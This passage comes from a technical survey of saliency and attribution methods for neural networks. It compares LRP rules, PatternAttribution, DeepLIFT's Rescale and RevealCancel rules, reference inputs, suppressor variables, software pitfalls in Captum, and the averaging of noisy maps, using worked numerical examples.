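which are never negative, so the argument for the collapse of the z+ rule carries over. Correlated inputs can produce negative fractions, and Sixt and colleagues could not prove that these matrices must collapse. Their evidence is empirical and comes from a single set of patterns. The leading singular value stood out much more than it did for the plain weights, and in some places the matrices of neighbouring layers were aligned in a way that made it stand out further.

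A collapse would explain why PatternAttribution fails the class and randomization tests even though it fixes the linear example. The regression check could not have detected the collapse, because it tests one neuron at a time and the collapse happens in the product of layers.

### Adding a constant to every image

An offset in the data can change a map even when there is no noise. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add a constant vector $m$ to every input and adjust the biases of the first layer to compensate:

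$$w^\top(x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b .$$

Suppose the same offset is added to every input and the first layer's biases are adjusted to cancel it. The network's activations, outputs and gradients all stay the same. "The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" argues that the attribution map should stay the same too, a requirement it calls input invariance.

Adding the same number to both inputs of the neuron with weights (1, −1) doesn't change its output, so the bias can stay the same. The LRP-0 attributions do change. They are (2, −1) for the input (2, 1), but become (1, 0) after subtracting 1 from both inputs and (0, 1) after subtracting 2. Moving the root point to (1, 1) or (2, 2) gives the same two results. A choice of data format, which a programmer may make for convenience, therefore has the same effect as a choice of root point.

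To test this on a real network, they trained a classifier with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a copy for pixel values from −1 to 0 by changing only the biases. Both networks were 98.3% accurate. They also tried a less uniform shift, which added a faint checkerboard to every image.

| Method | Same number added to all pixels | Checkerboard added |
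|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, PatternNet | map unchanged | map unchanged |
| Gradient × input | map changes | map changes |
| LRP-0 | map changes | map changes |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | map changes | map changes |
| Integrated Gradients, darkest pixel value as baseline | map unchanged | map changes |
| PatternAttribution | map unchanged | map unchanged |

The methods in the top row depend only on the weights or patterns and on which neurons are active, and the shift changes none of these. PatternAttribution is unaffected because adding a constant doesn't change a covariance. Averaging maps over noisy copies of the image does not help, since the average has the same problem as the underlying method.

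The effect can be misused. Kindermans and colleagues drew a cat and chose the shift so that the gradient multiplied by the shifted digit would reproduce the drawing. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible. Gradient × input, LRP-0 and both versions of Integrated Gradients then produced a cat as the explanation for a digit. Anyone looking at the picture would be suspicious, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that a similar manipulation of an audio or language model would be much harder to spot.

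A fairly simple remedy for methods with an explicit reference is to shift the reference with the data. For Integrated Gradients, this keeps the difference between input and baseline the same, so the map does not change. The failures in the table occur because the baseline kept its numerical value when the shift changed what that value meant. LRP-0 always measures from zero, so it has no baseline to adjust. Normalizing the data would undo these particular shifts, but Kindermans and colleagues warn that it would not protect against every transformation.

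In other LRP variants, only the rule for the pixels matters, because the hidden activations don't change. With the z+ rule, an offset can change the attribution. A neuron with weights (1, 1) and input (2, 1) divides its relevance into (0.67, 0.33), but if both inputs rise by 10 and the bias falls by 20, the shares become (0.52, 0.48). The w² rule is unaffected because it ignores the pixel values. The $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule uses their distance from the smallest and largest allowed values, so it is also unaffected if these bounds move with the data. This is a practical reason to use a separate rule for the lowest layer.

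### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call a feature like the noise sensor a suppressor variable. It has no association with the target but improves a prediction by removing noise from other features. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading, and an attribution method may then present age as a reason for the diagnosis. In photographs, lighting can be a suppressor variable.

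Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what many methods do in such a case. Their target is 1 or −1 and affects only the first of two features. Both features contain normally distributed noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The weights of the best possible classifier have the ratio

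$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2} .$$

For $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, one of the settings they use, the ratio is −1.01, so the uninformative feature has a slightly larger weight in magnitude than the informative one. With other values, its weight can be more than twice as large, so ignoring low scores would not remove the uninformative feature.

The gradient, Integrated Gradients, the usual forms of SHAP and several other methods gave the suppressor a nonzero score. The pattern gave it zero, as did a few methods that average the model's output over the data while holding one feature fixed. All the methods that gave zero use the statistics of the data. An earlier benchmark with 64 features, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), also found that many popular methods do poorly on this kind of problem.

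Occlusion tests can't resolve this question because they also assign importance to the suppressor. In the two-feature example, removing $x_2$ increases the prediction error whenever the noise is correlated. The tests will therefore rate a map that highlights the suppressor as more faithful than one that leaves it out.

Wilming and colleagues judge all these scores by one criterion, that a feature may count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. This works for linear examples but can fail when features interact. Suppose the label is positive if two independent numbers have the same sign. Neither number alone is associated with the label, yet together they determine it. Taken literally, the criterion would forbid crediting either number. *cc-Shapley* (2026) acknowledges that interactions can create information that no single variable contains.

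### Extending patterns to non-linear models

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use almost this example to test a successor to the pattern, called PatternLocal. The two numbers $s_1$ and $s_2$ are hidden behind noise $d$:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d .$$

The best classifier takes the sign of $s_1 s_2$, where $s_1 = x_1 - x_3$ and $s_2 = x_2 + x_3$. The derivative of this product with respect to the suppressor $x_3$ is $s_1 - s_2$, so the gradient nearly always gives the suppressor a nonzero attribution. PatternLocal first approximates the model around one input by a linear function with weights $w$, then computes a pattern from training examples, giving more weight to those near the input. Here the weights are $(s_2, s_1, s_1 - s_2)$, so the covariance of $x_3$ with the linear function,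 $\sigma_d^2 (w_1 - w_2 + w_3)$, is zero, and PatternLocal attributes nothing to the suppressor.

However, this calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. If it used only very close neighbours, the features would vary about equally in all directions, so their correlations would almost disappear and the pattern would turn back into the weight vector. PatternLocal therefore has to include enough distant examples to capture the noise, which makes the explanation less local.

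On a benchmark of simple shapes in smoothed noise, PatternLocal generally did better on the non-linear tasks than the other attribution methods, including DeepLIFT and Guided Backpropagation. But when the shapes could move and rotate, it was no better than two plain edge detectors, and sometimes worse. Gjølbye and colleagues note that it needs representative training data with aligned images, such as brain scans rather than holiday photographs. They also note that PatternNet and PatternAttribution had shown weaknesses on the same benchmark.

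*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines removing the correlations before training by whitening the features, which makes them uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. The result depends on the transformation. In the two-sensor example with both variances equal to 1, symmetric whitening changes the weights from (1, −1) to about (0.89, −0.45), so the transformed noise feature's weight is still half as large in magnitude as the other's. Subtracting the noise sensor from the first sensor would give (1, 0), but that requires knowing in advance which feature to subtract.

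### Attributions to parts of an image that carry no information

Attributions can credit uninformative features that don't help the model. Harshay Shah, Prateek Jain and Praneeth Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built images from two blocks in random order, one with a digit and one with a pattern unrelated to the label. The gradients of normally trained networks often marked both blocks. This can happen even in a linear classifier, which needs weights in both positions because the digit may appear in either. Its gradient is the same for every image, so it partly reflects where the digit was in other images, even though the gradient passes the randomization test.

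Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested five methods, including LRP-ε and LRP-αβ, on photographs of cats and dogs with a translucent watermark. The watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first training set, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, a measure of ranking quality that is 0.5 at chance and 1 at best, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the class.

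The maps hardly reflected this difference. For all three kinds of network, the watermarked area received about twice the average score when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether the network had learned from informative or uninformative watermarks explained only 2% to 3%. This weakens a well-known example of LRP's usefulness, in which it revealed that a classifier recognized horses by a photographer's watermark, because LRP might have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it.

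The study probably overstates the problem somewhat. Clark and colleagues took absolute values of the scores, which hides whether the watermark counted for or against "dog". High scores were also not always mistaken, because the watermark did affect the outputs of networks trained without watermarks. Their AUROC was 0.87 instead of 0.90 when half the images had one.

They also repeated the experiment with inverted colours, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less relevance than before the watermark, while LRP-αβ still gave it more. The LRP-ε result reversed because the method multiplies by the input. The watermark brightens the image, and bright pixels have values near zero in the inverted format, so their contributions are small. LRP-αβ seems to respond more to the watermark's edges, which remain after inversion.

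### Is it wrong to credit a suppressor?

LRP-0 is arguably right about the noise sensor. The output is $x_1 - x_2$, so it depends on $x_2$, and a method that scores $x_2$ at zero hides this dependence. In an appendix to their 2016 paper, Kindermans and colleagues themselves call LRP-0 a valid decomposition of the function that a ReLU network computes. If the second sensor broke and always reported zero, the prediction would change from $y$ to $y + \varepsilon$. An engineer who trusted the PatternAttribution scores might damage the model by removing that sensor to save money.

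Haufe and colleagues question what it means to say that a model uses such a feature. If the noise in the room increases, both sensors register it and the output stays the same. So the output depends on the second sensor's reading when everything else is fixed, but not on the noise that the sensor measures. The engineer needs to know about the reading, while a scientist who wants to find where $y$ shows up in the measurements needs the pattern.

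Problems arise when people mistake one answer for the other, which is easy to do with a saliency map. Haufe and colleagues describe a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be discriminating, or it may be using the attribute to remove an irrelevant difference from other features. An auditor can't tell which from the weight alone. Haufe and colleagues conclude that no current method can serve developers, doctors and regulators at once, and that a method's designers should state which question it answers.

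Stating which question an attribution should answer would help LRP-0 more than the z+ rule. LRP-0 can be said to explain the function, as long as the user knows that it measures contributions relative to an all-zero input, which may be a black, grey or white image depending on the data format. The same can't be said of the z+ rule, because it can give relevance to a pixel that neither influences the output nor helps remove noise.

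## DeepLIFT, signed relevance and the choice of reference input

LRP-0 measures every contribution from zero, whether or not zero is a meaningful value in the data. DeepLIFT measures contributions from a reference input that the user chooses. Among the methods that modify the backward pass, only DeepLIFT passed the class and randomization tests of Sixt and colleagues.

### Multipliers and their chain rule

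DeepLIFT first runs the network on the actual input and on the reference, so every neuron $t$ has an activation and a reference activation $t^0$. The difference is $\Delta t = t - t^0$. The contributions $C(x_i, t)$ of the neurons $x_i$ below must add up to it:

$$\sum_i C(x_i, t) = \Delta t .$$

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. It is DeepLIFT's version of conservation. Dividing a contribution by the difference that caused it gives a multiplier, and multipliers combine across layers much as derivatives do:

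$$m(x, t) = \frac{C(x, t)}{\Delta x}, \qquad m(x_i, z) = \sum_j m(x_i, y_j)\; m(y_j, z) .$$

One backward pass therefore yields a multiplier for every input feature. Multiplying it by the feature's own difference gives the score.

In a linear layer, the Linear rule assigns each input the contribution $w_i \Delta x_i$. A bias is the same for the input and the reference, so it cancels in the difference and receives no score. For a ReLU or another nonlinearity with a single input, the Rescale rule uses the ratio $\Delta y / \Delta x$, or the ordinary derivative when $\Delta x$ is nearly zero.

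The saturated network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ illustrates the chain rule. Between the reference 0 and the input 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is 0.5. The linear steps before and after it each have a multiplier of −1. The product of the three multipliers is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input difference of 2 gives a score of 1.

The Rescale rule also avoids jumps. For a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$, gradient × input jumps from 0 to about 10 when $x$ passes 10. At $x = 10.1$ it gives 10.1, while Rescale with a reference of 0 gives 0.1, the neuron's output.

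Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logit instead of the final probability. If the output is a sigmoid of $x_1 + x_2$ and the reference is (0, 0), the reference output is 0.5. For the input (50, 0), the first feature scores 0.5. For (100, 100), each feature scores only 0.25, because the output can't exceed 1 and the two features split the increase. For classifiers with several classes, they also suggest subtracting the mean contribution to all classes, which removes evidence that raises every logit equally.

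### A minimum computed with a ReLU

The smaller of two non-negative numbers can be written as

$$\min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2) .$$

For the input (5, 3) and the reference (0, 0), the ReLU receives 2 and outputs 2, so its Rescale multiplier is 1. The first input contributes 5 directly and −5 through the ReLU, so its score is 0. The second input contributes −3 to the ReLU, and the minus sign in front of the ReLU turns this into a score of 3. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients give the same scores, (0, 3).

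Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading, because the output would be 0 if the first input were 0. Their RevealCancel rule separates the positive part $\Delta x^+$ of a neuron's input difference from the negative part $\Delta x^-$. It then averages the effect of the positive part over two orders, with the negative part still absent and with it already present:

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^- + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\big] .$$

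The formula for $\Delta y^-$ swaps the two parts. Here $\Delta x^+ = 5$ and $\Delta x^- = -3$. The positive part raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 5 if added first and from 0 to 2 if added second, so its average contribution is 3.5. The negative part changes nothing if added first and lowers the output by 3 if added second, so its average contribution is −1.5. The first input therefore scores 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, and the second also scores 1.5.

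These averages are the Shapley values of the two parts. The rule considers only two orders, however many inputs the neuron has, so it takes little computation but only approximates the Shapley values of the individual inputs.

The answer (1.5, 1.5) is not obviously better. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) discuss the same choice for a minimum in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. Lowering the first input from 5 to 4 has no effect, which supports a score of 0, but lowering it to 0 reduces the output to 0.

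Experiments give some support to RevealCancel. In one test, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a digit classifier and tried to turn an 8 into a 3 or a 6 by erasing pixels. They subtracted the target class's pixel scores from those of the original class, then erased up to 157 pixels, 20% of the image, starting with the largest positive differences. RevealCancel changed the log-odds between the two classes more than the other backpropagation methods, and using Rescale in some layers made the results worse. Guided Backpropagation did poorly. Unlike the usual occlusion test, this one penalizes class insensitivity, because a method that produces the same map for both classes can't find the strokes that distinguish them.

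On artificial DNA sequences, using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the dense layer worked best. When the task was to detect whether two short patterns (motifs) were both present, Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and Rescale sometimes gave one of the motifs a score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the dense layer fixed this, but using it in the convolutional layers as well added noise, because it can pass scores through a ReLU whose output stays at 0. If such a ReLU receives contributions of 1 and −2, RevealCancel gives the two inputs 0.5 and −0.5, while Rescale gives both zero. According to *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018), the DeepLIFT software has used Rescale for convolutional layers and RevealCancel for dense layers by default since version 0.6.6.

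### Why DeepLIFT does not collapse

The Linear rule has a second job when the positive and negative parts have different multipliers. Let $m_k^+$ and $m_k^-$ be the multipliers for the two parts of upper neuron $k$'s input difference. A lower neuron $j$ whose activation is above its reference then has the multiplier

$$m_j = \sum_{k:\, w_{jk} > 0} w_{jk}\, m_k^+ \;+\; \sum_{k:\, w_{jk} < 0} w_{jk}\, m_k^- .$$

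If the activation is below its reference, $m_k^+$ and $m_k^-$ swap. Both multipliers therefore contribute to the same sum, in which negative weights keep their sign, so contributions from different upper neurons can cancel. Sixt and colleagues identify this swap as the reason DeepLIFT avoids rank-1 convergence.

With the Rescale rule, the two multipliers are equal and the sum uses the full weight matrix. The whole map becomes

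$$R = (x - x^0) \odot \big(W_1^\top D_1 \; W_2^\top D_2 \cdots W_n^\top v_c\big),$$

where the diagonal matrix $D_l$ contains the ratios $\Delta y/\Delta x$ of the ReLUs in layer $l$. This is the formula for the gradient, except that each ReLU now has a factor between 0 and 1 instead of exactly 0 or 1. The weights keep their signs and sizes, so there is no more reason to expect a collapse here than for the gradient.

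The two-pixel network with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ shows the effect of the exchange. Class A has the logit $h_1 - h_2$ and class B has the logit $h_1$. For the input (2, 1) and a black reference, DeepLIFT assigns the pixels (2, 0) for A and (2, 1) for B. The second pixel gets 0 for A because its multipliers, 1 through $h_1$ and −1 through $h_2$, cancel.

To test their explanation, Sixt and colleagues built a version of DeepLIFT without the exchange, so the positive chain used only positive weights and the negative chain used only negative ones. In the two-pixel network, nothing then reaches $h_2$ for class A, so both classes get (2, 1). In a deep network, the positive chain is a product of non-negative matrices and collapses like the z+ rule. The negative chain also collapses, because the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative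 entries.

Tests of cosine similarity convergence agreed with this prediction. The altered DeepLIFT was among the fastest methods to align two random relevance vectors, while the original did not align them. In the lowest layers of ResNet-50, however, the altered version had a similarity of 0, which Sixt and colleagues attribute to numerical instability.

The ablation is good evidence that cancellation matters, but negative entries alone don't guarantee it. LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 also has negative entries and still collapses.

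That DeepLIFT passes the randomization test therefore means that the upper layers can affect the shape of its maps, so a developer could hope to use it to find a fault in those layers. That it passes the class test means that different classes can get different maps. But the tests don't establish that the scores are correct. Rescale and RevealCancel give different scores for the minimum, and no randomization test could show which scores are right. Passing also doesn't remove the problems of the gradient. In a ReLU network without biases, Rescale with a zero reference is the same as gradient × input, including its noise and the credit it gives to a sensor that only measures noise.

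### What the reference changes

The scores also depend on the reference. Here are the scores for the minimum of (5, 3) with three references:

| Reference | Output difference | Rescale | RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | (0, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (0, 3) | 3 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| (5, 5) | −2 | (0, −2) | (0, −2) |

Under the same rule, the second input can have a score of 3, 0 or −2, depending on the reference. Each score is reasonable for its reference. For example, the second input holds the output down compared with (5, 5), so its score is negative. The two rules agree in the last two rows because only one input differs from the reference, and that input must receive the whole difference in output.

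In an image, a pixel equal to its reference value always scores zero, so with a black reference a black pixel can't be evidence for anything, even in a picture of a black cat. A white reference would move the problem to white pixels. Using a blurred copy of the image as the reference gives zero wherever blurring changes nothing, such as in a clear sky. Shrikumar and colleagues used a black reference for their digits, which makes sense because the background is black, but a photograph has no such natural background.

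Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the reference input for Integrated Gradients should give a network output close to zero and contain no signal. The first condition isn't enough, because someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly until the network gives "elephant" a score of zero. If that picture were the reference, the explanation of an elephant would partly reflect the microscope. Both a black image and an image of random noise meet the second condition, and they suggest that black may show edges more cleanly. This is a practical reason to prefer black, and it doesn't prove that a black reference gives the right scores.

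In genomics, the choice is easier to justify. A network usually receives each DNA position as four numbers, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. Shrikumar and colleagues used the background frequencies of A, C, G and T (0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3) at every position as a reference. No real sequence contains such fractions, so they also tried shuffling each sequence several times and averaging the scores over the shuffled copies. They report sensible results with both methods.

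Shuffling a sequence keeps its composition but destroys most motifs, which is close to the comparison a biologist wants. *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP*, from tangermeme, a toolkit for analysing models of DNA, likewise describes the choice of reference as critical but fairly straightforward in genomics. Using DeepLIFT with several references is known as DeepLIFT/SHAP. Its scores add up to the output minus the average output on the references, so an unusual reference has less influence. The user still has to decide what to shuffle and what to preserve.

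Sarpong and Commey also list the mean of the data and random training examples as possible references, and argue that studies should report which one they used. This is a sensible minimum, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether a difference between two DeepLIFT maps comes from the networks or the references.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Even with a fixed reference, DeepLIFT can score the same function in two ways. Sundararajan and colleagues require implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same attributions. They give this counterexample:

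$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) .$$

If $x_1$ is below 1, both networks output 0. Above 1, subtracting 1 before or after the inner ReLU gives the same result. Both networks output 1 for the input (3, 1) and 0 for the reference (0, 0).

In $f$, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its Rescale multiplier is 0.5. This multiplier applies to both features and gives the scores (1.5, −0.5). In $g$, the outer ReLU's multiplier is 1. The threshold now affects only the first feature, whose inner ReLU goes from 0 to 2 while $x_1$ goes from 0 to 3. The scores are (2, −1), so the second feature's negative score is twice as large as in $f$.

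This problem arises when a neuron has several inputs, because its multiplier then depends on their combined effect, and a different arrangement of the network combines them differently. Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the problem to the chain rule failing for finite differences. But their formula describes a single chain of functions, where the rule holds because the intermediate difference cancels.

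The three principles of Deng and colleagues allow both sets of scores, so they don't determine which is right. The first feature alone would raise the output to 2, and the second alone would leave it at 0. Together they produce 1, so their interaction effect is −1. The scores for $f$ split this effect equally between the features, while those for $g$ assign all of it to the second.

RevealCancel gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, but it isn't invariant in general. Take a neuron that outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, with the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0). RevealCancel gives the features the scores (1, 0). Now add a linear layer below the neuron that computes $u = x_1 - x_2$ and $v = x_2$, and let the neuron output $\mathrm{ReLU}(u + v)$. The function is the same, but $u$ is −2 and $v$ is 3, so RevealCancel gives them the multipliers 0.5 and 2/3. The scores become (0.5, 0.5), so $x_2$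 gets half the relevance even though it has no influence on the output. Rescale gives (1, 0) in both cases.

The z+ rule has a more serious version of this fault. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes an experiment on VGG-19 in which some regions of the image had no connection to the output. An extra linear layer then added contributions from these regions that cancelled in the next layer. The network's function stayed the same, but nearly all of the z+ relevance moved to the disconnected regions. A simple example is the output $x_1 + 100x_2 - 100x_2$ for the input (1, 1), with a separate neuron for each term. The positive contributions are 1 and 100, so the z+ rule gives 99% of the relevance to the second feature, while Rescale gives it 100 − 100 = 0.

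Implementation invariance matters most to someone who wants to know what function a network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that different initializations can lead training to different weights for the same function. Someone studying the internal calculation could accept some dependence on the implementation, but it is hard to see why moving a subtraction from one side of a ReLU to the other should double the evidence against a prediction. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* acknowledges that DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance, but found that, for hidden neurons, DeepLIFT with its default settings was faster and empirically better than a version of Integrated Gradients.

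Integrated Gradients satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only the gradients of the function. It typically needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input, while DeepLIFT needs one backward pass. Like DeepLIFT, it needs a reference input.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) uses a linear model to show that DeepLIFT can give redundant features unequal scores. For example, if two features always have the same value, $3x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1 + 2x_2$ agree on all the data, but for the input (1, 1) and a zero reference, the scores are (3, 1) for the first function and (2, 2) for the second. This is a weaker objection, because the functions differ whenever the two features differ. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value would give the same scores as DeepLIFT with this reference.

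### When software breaks the sum

In practice, the scores can be wrong because the software applies the rules to only some of the operations. Captum, a widely used library for explaining PyTorch models, can report a "convergence delta" that helps to detect this. The name has nothing to do with rank-1 convergence or with averaging. Captum's *DeepLift* documentation defines it through summation-to-delta, as the gap between the sum of the scores and the output difference:

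$$\delta = \sum_i R_i - \big(f(x) - f(x^0)\big) .$$

δ should be zero apart from rounding errors. If the software used the ordinary gradient for the ReLU in the saturated network above, the score would be 0 instead of 1, and δ would be −1. Captum's *FAQ* says that a model explained with DeepLIFT should not use the same module twice in the forward pass, because this can disturb the multipliers, and that it should not call nonlinearities as plain functions instead of modules. Captum's source code now contains rules for many such functions, so the restriction on functions seems partly out of date. PyHealth, a library for medical models, applies the Rescale rule only to ReLU, sigmoid and tanh and uses ordinary gradients for everything else.

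tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* demonstrates how much this can matter. The model predicts where a protein called GATA2 binds to DNA, and a custom layer condenses its predicted binding profile into one number. The software did not recognize this layer as nonlinear. For 20 shuffled references, the errors in the sum ranged from about 0.66 to 1.40. Once the user had registered the nonlinear part of the layer, they fell below one millionth.

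The errors were not obvious from the maps themselves. A strong binding motif stood out in both the faulty and corrected maps, although its scores were too high in the faulty one. A weaker motif stood out in the faulty map but disappeared after the correction, so a biologist could have reported a binding site that barely affected the model's output. tangermeme printed a warning, but the version of Captum in the demonstration produced the same faulty scores without one. Captum's newer rules for functions may prevent some of these errors.

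A large delta can also occur when the scores are correct. For DNA, users often correct the multipliers to account for each position holding exactly one letter. Captum calculates the delta after this correction, when the scores no longer have to add up. In the demonstration, it reported deltas between about −2.3 and −3.8 for correct scores. Captum's documentation does state that the check is valid only with the default way of calculating scores.

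A delta of zero also doesn't show that the scores are right, since very different scores can have the same sum. Captum supports only the Rescale rule for ReLUs, so it gives (0, 3) for the minimum of 5 and 3 if the programmer writes the minimum with a ReLU. But its source code has a separate rule for PyTorch's built-in minimum function. This rule averages over both orders of adding the inputs and gives (1.5, 1.5). The delta is zero in both cases.

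## Unstable denominators and the convergence of averaged maps

Scores can also be unreliable even when the software applies a rule correctly. LRP-0 divides by the sum of a neuron's contributions, which can be close to zero. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 1.00 and −0.99, the sum is 0.01 and the two inputs get relevances of 100 and −99. If the second contribution changes to −0.999, the relevances become 1,000 and −999. Bach and colleagues noted in 2015 that these scores have no upper limit.

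### When a small denominator does harm

In a ReLU network without biases, small denominators do no harm as long as every layer uses LRP-0, because each neuron's relevance is then its output multiplied by its gradient. The neuron above outputs 0.01, so its relevance can be 1 only if its gradient is 100. With a gradient of 1, its relevance is 0.01, and the inputs get 1.00 and −0.99, which are their contributions.

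This cancellation fails when a neuron's relevance is out of proportion to the denominator. For example, suppose the neuron has a bias of 0.99 and the rule leaves biases out of the denominator. The neuron then outputs 1.00 and can easily have a relevance of 1, but its contributions still sum to 0.01, so the inputs receive relevances of 100 and −99.

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, blame small denominators for poor LRP-0 maps. They trained a network with three dense layers on handwritten digits against an uneven grey background, and it classified 91% of the validation images correctly. LRP-0 often ranked irrelevant pixels highest, and its results on VGG-16 were also disappointing. Their diagnosis may be only partly right, because gradient × input, which involves no division, is also noisy in deep networks. A comparison with gradient × input would have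 shown how much of the noise comes from the denominators.

Nyiri and Gibaru's own rule multiplies each contribution by the upper neuron's relevance and divides by the number of inputs instead of the sum of the contributions. In the example, this gives 0.5 and −0.495. The rule has no parameter to tune, and they say it conserves relevance up to a factor. But by their formula, this factor depends on the neuron's summed contributions, so it differs between neurons and gives strongly active ones more weight.

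### What ε removes

With ε = 0.1, LRP-ε gives the two inputs about 9.1 and −9.0. These scores are much smaller than 100 and −99, but they add up to only 0.09, so 91% of the neuron's relevance is lost. Captum's documentation suggests checking LRP by comparing the total relevance with the output, and warns that rules with an ε disturb this check. This neuron alone would produce a gap of 0.91 even though the calculation is correct.

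Neurons with small sums lose a larger share of their relevance. A neuron with a positive sum $s$ passes on the fraction $s/(s+\varepsilon)$, which for ε = 0.1 is 99% when the sum is 10 and 9% when it is 0.01. In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-ε is therefore gradient × input with less relevance passing through weakly active neurons. Sarpong and Commey treat the two methods as equivalent on such networks, which is accurate only if ε is small compared with the activations.

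Reducing the relevance of weak neurons can be useful. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) recommends ε for sparser and less noisy maps, but warns that numerical inconsistencies can remain in very deep models. The losses also compound across layers, so if each of 16 layers passes on 80% of the relevance, less than 3% reaches the pixels.

ε has no standard value. Arras and colleagues used 0.001, while *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used 1 in the classification layer. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) used $10^{-16}$, in a rule that counts only positive contributions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding $10^{-16}$ to 1 still gives 1, so this value only prevents division by zero. An ε of 1 halves the relevance that a neuron with a sum of 1 passes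 on, but hardly affects a neuron with a sum of 50. A reported ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the activations are.

LRP-αβ avoids cancellation by using separate denominators for positive and negative contributions. But *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* found it quite unstable for β other than 0 when the inputs or weights contained many zeros. This can happen when the only negative contribution becomes zero. With α = 2 and β = 1, contributions of 1 and −0.001 get relevances of 2 and −1, and these stay the same however small the negative contribution is. If that contribution becomes exactly zero, the relevances are 2 and 0, so their total jumps from 1 to 2. The z+ rule gives 1 and 0 in both cases.

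### Averaging over altered copies

Another way to deal with erratic maps is to average many of them. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input, computes the gradient for each noisy copy, and takes the average:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla f(x + \eta_i), \qquad \eta_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) follows the recommendations of SmoothGrad's inventors and averages maps over about 50 noisy copies of the input, using noise with a standard deviation of 5% to 20% of the input range. SmoothLRP averages LRP maps in the same way. Test-time augmentation instead changes properties such as brightness or colour, for example to imitate differences in staining between tissue samples. These changes should not move anything in the image, because the average would then mix scores from different parts of it.

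As the number of copies grows, the average should approach the expected map over all alterations. Sarpong and Commey note that for signed gradients, this expected map is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is the original output averaged over the noise. SmoothGrad therefore explains a well-defined function that differs slightly from the original. This result doesn't carry over to the z+ rule because it depends on the gradient being a derivative.

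An average may never settle if the scores have no upper limit in size. If a pixel's score is $1/s$ and $s$ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, about one in 1,000 copies will have an $s$ within 0.001 of zero. Its score is larger than 1,000 in size, so it alone shifts the average of those copies by more than 1. Using more copies doesn't help, because about one in 10,000 will have an $s$ within 0.0001 of zero, which is enough to shift the larger average by more than 1 too. An ε of 0.1 limits each score to 10 in size, so the average settles.

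A running average can still be inaccurate when each additional step barely changes it. *DAVE* (2026), an averaging method for vision transformers, tracks this change and finds that it becomes small after about 100 steps. But adding one map to an average of 100 moves it by only about a hundredth of the typical distance between a single map and the average, while the average's own error is about a tenth of that distance.

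### Bounds on the error

In their 2025 paper on averaged maps, Binder and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to bound this error. Let $Z$ be the score of one pixel, and suppose that it always lies in an interval of length $r$. Then the average over $m$ independent copies satisfies

$$P\big(|\bar Z_m - \mathbb{E}[Z]| \ge t\big) \;\le\; 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2mt^2}{r^2}\right).$$

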